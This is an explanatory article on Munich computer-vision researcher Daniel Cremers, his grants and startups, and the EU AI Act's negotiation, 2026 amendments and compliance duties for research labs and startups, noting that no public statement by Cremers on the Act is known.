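# Daniel Cremers on AI regulation and the EU AI Act

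## Daniel Cremers and the negotiation of the EU AI Act

Daniel Cremers is a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich, where his chair covers computer vision and AI. The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. As of December 2026, there is no known public statement by Cremers for or against the Act. The public record covers his career, research grants, companies and a number of interviews about where AI is heading. In a May 2026 interview, he set out what Germany must do to stay competitive in AI. *Daniel Cremers Featured in Everlast AI* (2026), a summary of that interview, does not mention regulation. It was published by the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a publicly funded research centre of the city's two large universities, where Cremers is one of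 the directors. Several of his interviews exist only as recordings, so he may have mentioned the Act without it appearing in print.

### Posts, grants and companies

Cremers came to Munich in 2009 from the University of Bonn. He works on computer vision, which uses computers to identify what is in an image and how the scene is laid out in three dimensions. Self-driving cars and robots need this information to move around safely. Some of his funding comes from the EU. Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Dr. Daniel Cremers* lists five grants from the European Research Council, which funds basic research for the EU: a Starting Grant in 2009, a Consolidator Grant in 2015, an Advanced Grant in 2020, and two Proof of Concept Grants, in 2014 and 2018, which help researchers develop a result for practical use. In 2016 he received the Leibniz Prize, the biggest award in German academia. Besides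 MCML, he directs the Munich Data Science Institute and the Munich unit of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, according to GESDA's *Daniel Cremers*, a profile from a Geneva science foundation.

Cremers also co-founded the technology startup Artisense and, later, SE3. PRAIRIE's *CREMERS Daniel*, a biography from a Paris AI institute, adds that he has been an adviser and private investor to several startups. MCML reported in November 2026 that SE3 had raised $30 million. The company grew out of his laboratory, where the two other founders were doctoral students, and he is its chief science officer. *SE3, a German startup building 'spatial intelligence' for military drones* (Kahn, 2026) describes software that merges video and sensor data from drones and ground vehicles into a single 3D map, which soldiers can query in plain language. SE3 has contracts with the German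 armed forces and in Ukraine. *Munich’s SE3 raises $30M to give Europe’s drones spatial intelligence* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's claim that it has shipped thousands of systems in two years. Its chief executive told Kahn that defence will bring in the revenue for at least the next twelve months, while a small team starts to explore civilian robotics.

Cremers has a stake in both public research money and startups, and a law on AI could affect both. These interests don't establish his opinion of the Act, though. A founder might resent its paperwork, or might welcome it because customers trust a product that meets a common standard. In *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024), Plattform Lernende Systeme, the German expert network on AI, weighed legal certainty and the selling point of "AI made in Europe" against the danger of holding back innovation. Someone in Cremers' position could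 give either side more weight.

### What the Act regulates

The Act is meant to make the EU's single market work better and get more people and firms to use "human-centric and trustworthy AI", while keeping health, safety and fundamental rights well protected. Recital 1 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, restates these aims. The Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

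The Act regulates most AI systems according to their use, which it sorts into four classes of risk. *EU AI Act* (Balta, 2024) gives an example of each. Social scoring, where an authority or company rates people by their behaviour, is an unacceptable risk, and the Act bans it. Software that evaluates people for a personnel department is high-risk. A chatbot on a technical hotline carries limited risk, so its provider mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. A spam filter falls in the lowest class, which carries practically no duties.

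Most of the work for companies concerns high-risk systems. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, must manage its risks, document it and make human oversight possible. Some high-risk systems stand alone, like the personnel software. Others are part of products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The two groups now have different deadlines.

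Classifying AI systems by use works badly for large language models, because the same model can write a poem and rank job applicants. The Act therefore has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models", which most people called "foundation models" during the negotiations. These rules nearly prevented the whole law from being adopted.

### From proposal to law

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. ChatGPT had come out the week before. The Commission's proposal had no separate rules for models of that kind, so the European Parliament had to decide how far the law should apply to them.

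Researchers tried to influence that decision early. In April 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open data for training AI, sent members of the European Parliament *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. The signatories said they welcomed regulation but wanted to protect open-source research, in which developers release a model's code and data for others to inspect and reuse. They argued that if the law treated every foundation model as high-risk, universities and small firms would drop out and Europe would depend on a few foreign companies. They asked for public supercomputers for studying open models and for lighter rules on those models. ELLIS supported the letter as an organisation. Cremers, who heads the network's Munich unit, is not among the individual supporters, and the network's support is not evidence of his own view.

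Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, went further than the Commission's. It set duties for foundation models regardless of their use. It also sought to add large platforms' recommender systems and AI that could influence elections to the high-risk list, and to let citizens complain about developers who break the rules. At the press briefing transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023), Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, explained that the people affected needed their own way to challenge developers, because developers would mostly certify their own compliance against standards written largely by industry.

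Business leaders responded with an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which had more than 160 signatories, including the chief executives of Siemens and Renault and the three founders of the French AI company Mistral. They said the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty, and that companies would move abroad and investors would pull out. They still wanted duty of care, labelling of AI-generated content and safety tests before release, and said that these "must be enforced". But they objected to fixing the details in statute and preferred broad principles that an expert body could adapt over time. Cremers did not sign this letter either. Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), did sign it, but five months later he was publicly arguing for binding rules on foundation models.

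In September, a second letter from the open-source camp, LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), asked legislators to regulate the applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Björn Ommer, a computer-vision professor at LMU Munich, supported it. In January 2024 he also spoke on the Act at the press briefing recorded in Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024). Cremers has no comparable public record of engagement with the law.

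In November 2023, during the final talks between the Commission, Council and Parliament, Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, the three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself, and proposed that developers commit themselves to codes of conduct. They said this would keep room for innovation in Europe.

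Both academics at the Science Media Center Germany briefing on 7 December, held during the negotiations, thought this was a mistake. Hacker objected that a company can simply abandon self-regulation, as Twitter had done under Elon Musk. Wachter compared a faulty foundation model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead, and said it makes little sense to force every household to install a filter while leaving the spring as it is. She also said that if a model has so many uses that nobody can foresee the risks, as developers argued, that is a reason to call it high-risk.

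Hacker also cited a new study by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, which estimated that complying with Parliament's proposal would add about one percent to the cost of developing a top model, then around €60 million. He concluded that Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha could afford it. If the estimate is right, this seems a fair reply to the claim that the rules would crush Europe's model developers. It does little to address the worry in the LAION letters, since a university group that releases a small open model has no €60 million budget to absorb the cost. It also leaves open what the high-risk rules would cost a startup that sells a product.

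Negotiators resolved the impasse with a compromise that Spain, then chairing the Council, had proposed on 28 November. It split foundation models into two tiers. Every developer would have to be open about training data and have a procedure for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to manage risks, secure their models against attack and carry out red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The tier depended on the amount of computation used in training. Spain had suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, while Hacker wanted 10²⁴ so that the leading models of the day would fall under the stricter rules. The final Act set the threshold at 10²⁵.

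The Council and Parliament reached a deal on the Act on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. Germany, France and Italy had failed to keep binding rules on AI models out of the Act, but the rules that remained were fairly light for most models. The Act also exempts open-source models from part of the documentation requirements. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

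### The digital omnibus and the dates that apply now

The Act's provisions were scheduled to apply in stages after it entered into force, but implementation soon fell behind. Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its supervisory authorities, which Science Media Center Germany's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* attributes to the early collapse of the governing coalition in late 2024. The technical standards that set out how companies can comply were also late.

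In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through a "digital omnibus", a package that changes several laws together. Parliament approved the amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the new regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The regulation's recitals say key deadlines were delayed because standards and national authorities were late, which together had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. In the Council's announcement, carried in *Artificial Intelligence* on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna described the change more broadly, as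 a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

The omnibus mainly postpones deadlines, but it also changes some of the Act's rules. It narrows the definition of a "safety component", so an AI function that only assists the user or improves performance does not make a product high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission can instead add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law. The omnibus makes the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

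High-risk rules for stand-alone systems were due on 2 August 2026 and will now apply sixteen months later. For systems inside regulated products the date moved back by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. The full schedule, following European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, is now this:

| Date | What applies |
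|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans, definitions, rules on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; start of enforcement for the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content from systems already on the market before August 2026 |
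| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised environment for testing AI) in every member state |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

The official pages differ only on the sandbox date. The Council of the EU's timeline lists 2 December 2027, but the Commission, Parliament's summary and the Council's own press release all give 2 August 2027.

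## What Cremers has said in public about AI and its rules

Cremers appeared in public fairly regularly while the EU negotiated, adopted and amended the Act. He mostly explained computer vision or discussed AI research in Munich. MCML's reports of these appearances quote him twice, both times in late 2024, and neither remark is about regulation. Otherwise, MCML and the event hosts mostly list only the topics he covered.

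### Appearances before the deal on the Act

In August 2022, more than a year after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Cremers and his fellow director Bernd Bischl gave an interview to the Munich newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. According to MCML (2022), the interview was about the future of AI research in Munich and the centre's growing role there. The notice does not quote either director or mention regulation.

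That October all three MCML directors, Cremers, Bischl and Thomas Seidl, spoke for almost an hour on an episode of a trade podcast, Industrial AI Podcast's *MCML* (2022). According to the episode notes, the hosts asked where core AI research should happen, what its priorities should be, and how universities should respond to competition for talent and to rivals such as Meta, Alphabet and Amazon's cloud business. The directors may well have proposed public funding in response to the last question, but the notes list only the questions.

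Cremers's next known appearance was a lecture in the Deutsches Museum's series for the general public. MCML (2023) reported on it on 17 December, eight days after negotiators agreed on the Act. He began with chess computers and the basics of machine learning, then explained how the software in self-driving cars tells the road from areas where a car cannot drive and reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from flat images. MCML's summary is entirely technical, but he may have touched on rules in passing, since self-driving cars raise questions of safety and liability. A recording is on YouTube.

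### Appearances since the deal

In early 2024 Cremers talked to Josef Griesbauer, a professor at Kempten University of Applied Sciences, on Griesbauer's YouTube channel. The topics listed in MCML's *Daniel Cremers About AI and Machine Learning* (2024) are more philosophical than usual for him: what intelligence is, whether there is free will, and how emotions matter to AI. They also discussed what AI might mean for the future, but MCML does not say whether that included the EU AI Act, which was then awaiting final approval.

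Later that year he joined politicians on a panel at the first Munich AI Day, which MCML organised. The other panellists included Markus Blume, Bavaria's science minister, and Tina Klüwer, a department director at the federal research ministry. One of their topics was whether society accepts developments in AI. The press release on idw, a German science news service, quotes Blume and the vice presidents of both Munich universities, but not Cremers. Blume said that "the biggest risk with AI is not being there" and that Bavaria wanted to shape the technology according to its own values. He also listed what the state was paying for, including more than 130 additional AI professorships and its own computing infrastructure.

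The first of his two recorded remarks comes from a Technical University of Munich event for mid-sized businesses, which MCML reported on 6 November 2024, three months after the Act entered into force. Cremers said that scientists and companies alike are driven by the certainty that "everything that exists can be made even better". According to MCML's *Daniel Cremers at TUM Talk for Mid-Sized Businesses* (2024), the talk also covered uses of AI in various industries and how digital advances make firms more competitive. The summary does not mention the cost of complying with the Act, which a speaker could easily have raised with that audience.

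A month later he gave an interview to his university's news service. "The goal of AI is to make our lives easier," he said, and he hoped it would help especially with routine tasks. This reveals little about his view of regulation, because someone with that goal might favour strict rules so that people can rely on AI, or light ones so that useful products arrive sooner. MCML's *Daniel Cremers on AI's Role in Improving Lives* (2024) also describes his work as addressing "ethical challenges and societal impacts", but names no particular challenge.

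In February 2025, the month the Act's first bans began to apply, Cremers attended the AI Action Summit in Paris and met Philippe Baptiste, the French science minister. MCML's *Daniel Cremers at AI Action Summit* (2025) does not include what they discussed. He also joined four other researchers at a scientific symposium on generative AI, held at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris as part of the summit, to discuss the mathematics behind these systems, how to scale them up, and their use in science and creative work. MCML's account of his part in the summit, a political event, is almost all about research.

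Three months later he was due to speak in Boston on the future of interdisciplinary and transatlantic AI research, alongside researchers from Harvard, Boston University and IBM. *MCML Delegation Visit*, the announcement by co-organiser DWIH New York, does not list regulation as a topic.

The Everlast AI interview of May 2026 is the most likely place to find a view from Cremers on regulation. MCML reported it about three weeks before the European Parliament voted to postpone the Act's high-risk rules. MCML's summary is mostly about technology. Cremers argued that the next breakthrough will come from "world models", AI systems that understand and predict the three-dimensional physical world and are needed for robots and self-driving cars. He compared Tesla with Waymo, and said his team had anticipated the ideas behind AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, years earlier.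 MCML does not list his recommendations for keeping Germany competitive, which could concern research money, computing power, recruitment or the law.

A few of Cremers's other appearances are harder to date. According to LearnOpenCV, he discussed his path from physics to AI, the European Conference on Computer Vision, and cooperation between science and the IT industry on a podcast for entrepreneurs. His university page links to public lectures, including one in German on the past and future of AI.

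### Does he see regulation as protection or as a burden?

Cremers is not known to have described regulation as protecting citizens, as hampering research and startups, or as both. Two of MCML's summaries mention competitiveness, but the word is MCML's, and competitiveness can be an argument for the Act as well as against it.

Cremers also has no known proposal for a rule, an institution or a funding measure. He sat on GESDA's Anticipation Committee in 2025, but the foundation's profile of him contains no policy recommendations. If he has made a proposal, it is most likely in the Everlast interview or the 2022 podcast, because both dealt with what Germany or its universities should do.

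### How much the silence tells us

MCML sometimes mentions regulation when its researchers talk about it. For example, its media list notes that the philosopher Sven Nyholm stressed the importance of legal restrictions on AI in a June 2024 newspaper article about Indian election campaigns. If Cremers had made the Act a main theme of an interview, MCML might well have said so. This is weak evidence, because the summaries are only a few sentences long and could easily leave out a brief comment. It also concerns only what he talked about, not what he thinks.

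He also seems to give fewer interviews than some of his colleagues. Up to November 2025, the list has two entries for Cremers (the Süddeutsche Zeitung interview and the Griesbauer talk) and thirteen for Björn Ommer. But it leaves out the Industrial AI Podcast and the interview with his own university, and may miss other appearances.

His absence from the signatories of LAION's first letter and the business leaders' letter adds little to what is known about his views. A list of media appearances would not show whether he has signed other letters, on the Act or on pausing AI development, or given evidence to a parliament.

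## What the Act asks of research and startups like his

The Act imposes almost no duties on a computer-vision laboratory that publishes its results. For a startup that turns those results into a product, the duties range from heavy to almost none, depending on the customer. This analysis is based on the text of the law and other people's research, and none of it comes from Cremers.

### The research exemption

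Two paragraphs of Article 2 keep research outside the Act. Article 2(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Putting a system into service means supplying it for its first use, whether to someone else or in-house. A program that a laboratory writes and uses only to analyse its own measurements would be exempt.

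Other AI tools don't become exempt just because a scientist uses them, according to recital 25 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. TU Dresden's *Auswirkungen der KI-Verordnung auf die Forschung* (2025), a briefing on how the Act affects research, gives the example of a medical study that uses another developer's system to detect breast cancer. The university must then report serious incidents and have suitable people oversee the system, among other duties.

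Article 2(8), which matters more for a laboratory's daily work, exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model, even one meant for sale, until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption applies equally to universities and companies' development departments. Both must still follow other EU law, such as data protection law when they film people on a street.

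The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Driving a car through Munich to record images is probably still ordinary development, but letting the software steer the car through traffic is a real-world test. For many high-risk systems, the developer of such a test needs a testing plan and other safeguards. For cars, the European Union's July 2026 amendment lets member states set up their own testing frameworks, under which the developer must agree a plan with the authorities.

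According to the Dresden briefing, the exemption for purely scientific systems will probably rarely apply once a university releases a system. One of its examples is an AI assistant that helps students with their studies. Even if the assistant comes out of a research project, research is no longer its sole purpose once students rely on it. The university becomes its provider and must at least make sure students know they are dealing with an AI.

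### Can publishing code bring a researcher under the Act?

Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that the Act applies to academics far more often than they realise. They are mainly concerned about researchers uploading code and models alongside a paper, which the big machine-learning conferences encourage. Anyone in the EU can download software from a platform such as GitHub, and a product can be on the market even if it is free. If the upload counts as placing the system on the market, Article 2(8) no longer exempts the system. Article 2(6) may not exempt it either, because it mentions only systems "put into service". The Act also exempts open-source systems, but not if they are high-risk.

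On this reading, a doctoral student who uploads a program for grading exams could become the provider of a high-risk system. The student would have to manage its risks and keep its documentation up to date long after the paper came out.

The most important objection Wernick and Meding discuss concerns the words "commercial activity". Making a product available on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, which a university group that gives its code away doesn't seem to be doing. The Commission's guide to EU product rules calls for a case-by-case judgement based on how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions. Occasional supply by charities or hobbyists doesn't count as commercial. Wernick and Meding reply that the term is broad enough to include non-profit organisations and professional work, and that the Act names public authorities among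 possible providers.

Wernick and Meding are right that the wording leaves a gap, but it is probably smaller than they suggest. A public authority can be a provider just by building a system for its own use, so its inclusion in the definition is little evidence of whether a free upload is commercial. A group that uploads code with a paper and sells nothing related to it has a good case that it falls outside the Act. The case is weaker if the same people also run a company that sells a product built on the code. They also warn that in-house research on banned systems could create liability. This seems to go too far, since Article 2(6) exempts purely scientific systems from the whole Regulation, including the bans.

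The argument also matters only for research on AI that the Act regulates heavily, such as face recognition, software for schools and employers, or general-purpose models. Most computer vision is not in these categories.

Wernick and Meding asked the EU to confirm researchers' freedom to publish, either by revising the Act or by issuing an authoritative interpretation. The July 2026 amendment changed other parts of Article 2 but left both research provisions as they were. For now, Wernick and Meding advise researchers to release only the model, without a user interface or other components that would make it a complete system, and to state that the model is for scientific use only and not for high-risk purposes. They admit that nobody knows how far such disclaimers would protect a researcher.

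### An example: 3D scenes from two cameras

Suppose a laboratory writes software that reconstructs a scene in 3D from two cameras mounted side by side. A neural network compares the two images and estimates the distance to each point.

If the laboratory only publishes a paper about it, Article 2(8) applies and the Act imposes no duties, because there is no product yet that anyone would need protection from.

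Next, the laboratory releases the code under an open-source licence. The software measures distances, which is not a high-risk purpose, and it does only one task, so it isn't a general-purpose model. Even if Wernick and Meding are right that an upload can put software on the market, releasing this software would create practically no duties.

If another company later turns the code into a high-risk product, Article 25 makes that company the provider, but the original developer may have to help it with documentation and technical access. The developer can avoid this by clearly specifying that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one, so it is worth saying this in the release notes. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must also sign a written agreement with the manufacturer, unless they share a tool like this one publicly under an open-source licence. These rules mainly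 protect the manufacturer, who needs to know how the software can fail, and indirectly the people who use the finished product.

#### The carmaker

Now a startup sells the software to a carmaker, which uses it for emergency braking. A failure could kill a pedestrian, so the software is a safety component. But cars have their own approval law, and most of the Act does not apply directly to them or to the other products listed in Section B of its Annex I. The startup therefore has none of the Act's usual duties for high-risk systems.

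The EU intends to add matching AI requirements to the laws for these products "in due course", according to the recitals of the July 2026 amendment. Until then, passengers and pedestrians depend on existing vehicle safety law for protection. The startup's paperwork will be set by that law and by its contract with the carmaker.

#### The robot maker

Industrial robots count as machinery, which the July 2026 amendment moved into the same group as cars. For machinery, the EU has set a deadline of 2 August 2028 for the new AI requirements in machinery law to apply. In the meantime, the law's existing health and safety requirements, which protect the people who work next to the robots, remain fully applicable, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

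The new requirements will matter to the startup only if its software affects safety. For example, software that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close is a safety component, but software that helps the arm pick up parts faster is one only if a failure could endanger someone.

#### The police

The rules are strictest when police want to identify people. A 3D reconstruction can't identify anyone on its own, so the startup would have to add something like face recognition. The Act bans police from using such systems in real time in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, a member state must first pass a law permitting it, as Philipp Hacker explained at the January 2024 briefing recorded by Science Media Center Germany.

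The Act allows systems that identify people in recorded footage but classes them as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, the startup will have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, which include checking the quality of its training data. It may also need an outside body to assess the system. Biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone high-risk systems that can require this. These rules protect people who walk past a camera and have no say in whether the police buy the product.

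The protection has gaps. Hacker criticised a nearly final draft for letting an administrative authority, rather than a judge, approve live identification. He also objected that each country would supervise its own police, giving the example of a Hungarian authority checking whether Hungarian police were using face recognition against opposition protesters. He thought the rules for recorded footage were too weak, because police could wait a few days and search it for political purposes.

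The startup would also get a grace period from the high-risk rules if it put its system on the market before December 2027 and didn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so police could use this one for more than two and a half years before the startup had to meet the requirements. The ban on live identification applies even during the grace period.

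#### Military customers

SE3's current business differs from all of these cases. The Act does not apply to AI systems made exclusively for military or defence purposes, so SE3 has no duties under it for systems it sells only to armed forces. If the company moves into civilian robotics, its position will be closer to that of the startup selling to a robot maker.

### Relief for small firms

The Act offers small firms supervised trials, simpler paperwork and lower fines. The trials take place in regulatory sandboxes, where a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. The company can also test it there in real-world conditions.

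The sandboxes are of limited use to the 3D startup. High-risk systems in cars and machinery can enter them only after the EU writes the AI requirements into the laws for those products. The police system could enter one now if its country has one. The EU's AI Office may set up another sandbox that gives small firms priority, but only for systems the Office supervises. These are mostly systems built on a company's own general-purpose model or part of a very large online platform.

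The July 2026 amendment also made compliance simpler for small firms. They will be able to use a shorter form for technical documentation once the Commission has designed it. Most can also set up a simplified quality management system, which only the smallest companies could do before. Wernick and Meding would like similar support for public research institutions, which also have few lawyers and administrators.

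Fines depend on the type of infringement. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the maximum for each as a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies can be fined up to whichever is higher. For small firms and startups it is whichever is lower, under Article 99(6) as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A startup with €2 million in turnover would face these limits:

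| Infringement | Limits in Article 99 | Maximum for the startup |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €140,000 |
| Most other duties | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €60,000 |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €20,000 |

Without this rule, the startup could in theory owe €35 million, more than seventeen times its annual turnover. A fine of €140,000 would hurt, but the company could probably survive it. Being shut out of the EU market, which Hacker described as the last resort for noncompliance, would be far worse for a startup with only one product.

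### Evidence on the burden

There is little evidence on what the Act costs startups, and some of it comes from organisations that exist to promote AI. *AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022) covers the expected impact on startups across Europe. Liebl and Klein work for appliedAI, a Munich initiative that helps businesses adopt AI, and ran the survey with AI associations from several other countries. One of these partners warned that the Act could "crush the AI ecosystem in the EU" as companies considered leaving.

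The survey came out in December 2022, a year before the deal on the Act, so it shows startups' fears about a draft rather than the final rules' actual effects. The partners also said openly that they wanted to make Europe more competitive in AI. But later events supported Liebl's complaint that startups already had to develop products that would comply, without standards or tools to help them. In 2026, the EU itself gave late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

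*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) is a more recent study, commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung and supported by the German AI Association. The researchers held 15 interviews in September and October 2025, most lasting 38 to 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants. They chose civil society organisations and companies of different sizes, from sectors including healthcare, banking and the car industry.

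Most participants supported the Act's aims. Companies complained about overlapping laws, unclear risk categories and too much documentation, and the study concludes that the burden on small firms is disproportionate. The consequences it lists include longer development times, sceptical investors and companies that avoid high-risk products altogether. Civil society groups were more worried that simplifying the Act would weaken people's rights.

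With so few interviews, the study can show what kinds of problems companies have, but not how common they are. It also predates the July 2026 amendment, which dealt with some of the complaints. For example, Hacker and colleagues recommended relying more on sector-specific laws, and the EU has since done this for machinery. They also proposed changes to the research exemptions, which the EU has not made.

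It is also not obviously bad for a company to avoid high-risk products. If the 3D startup turns down the police contract because of the Act, it loses revenue, but the people in front of the cameras may be better off. If a similar startup gives up on a medical product that would have helped patients, the loss is much harder to justify. Hacker said in January 2024 that AI is often needed most in high-risk areas such as medicine and education.

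### Two Munich researchers on the Act

At the same briefing, Björn Ommer, whose group helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, welcomed the Act's efforts at transparency and its focus on how people use AI. He also welcomed the research exemption and took it to cover his own work, a more confident reading than Wernick and Meding's. He worried mainly about companies that build products on such research. Large firms already have legal departments, he said, but small ones feared that they would need more lawyers than developers, a description he called somewhat polemical. He hoped it would not come to that, and wanted clear rules so that companies would not have to wait for courts to decide what is allowed.

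Ommer also argued that Europe needs its own computing power for AI, because it depends too heavily on foreign companies. Lighter regulation would not solve this problem.

Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician at LMU Munich, is working on the cost of compliance. She is also a principal investigator at MCML, according to MCML's *Gitta Kutyniok on Supporting Companies With the EU’s AI Act* (2025). She leads the research for the Bavarian AI Act Accelerator, a project funded by the state's digital ministry that includes scientists from Cremers's university. According to LMU's *Helping companies implement the EU’s AI Act* (2025), the researchers want to translate the Act's requirements into a formal language and then build software that automatically checks whether an AI system meets them. Kutyniok said this would let companies and testing centres throughout Europe evaluate AI in a simple, consistent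 and fair way. The project also offers training and help with risk assessment and documentation.

If the software works, it could save small firms a lot of the manual work they complain about. A program can tell whether a document is complete, but the effectiveness of human oversight will be harder to check because it depends on how people use the AI system in practice.
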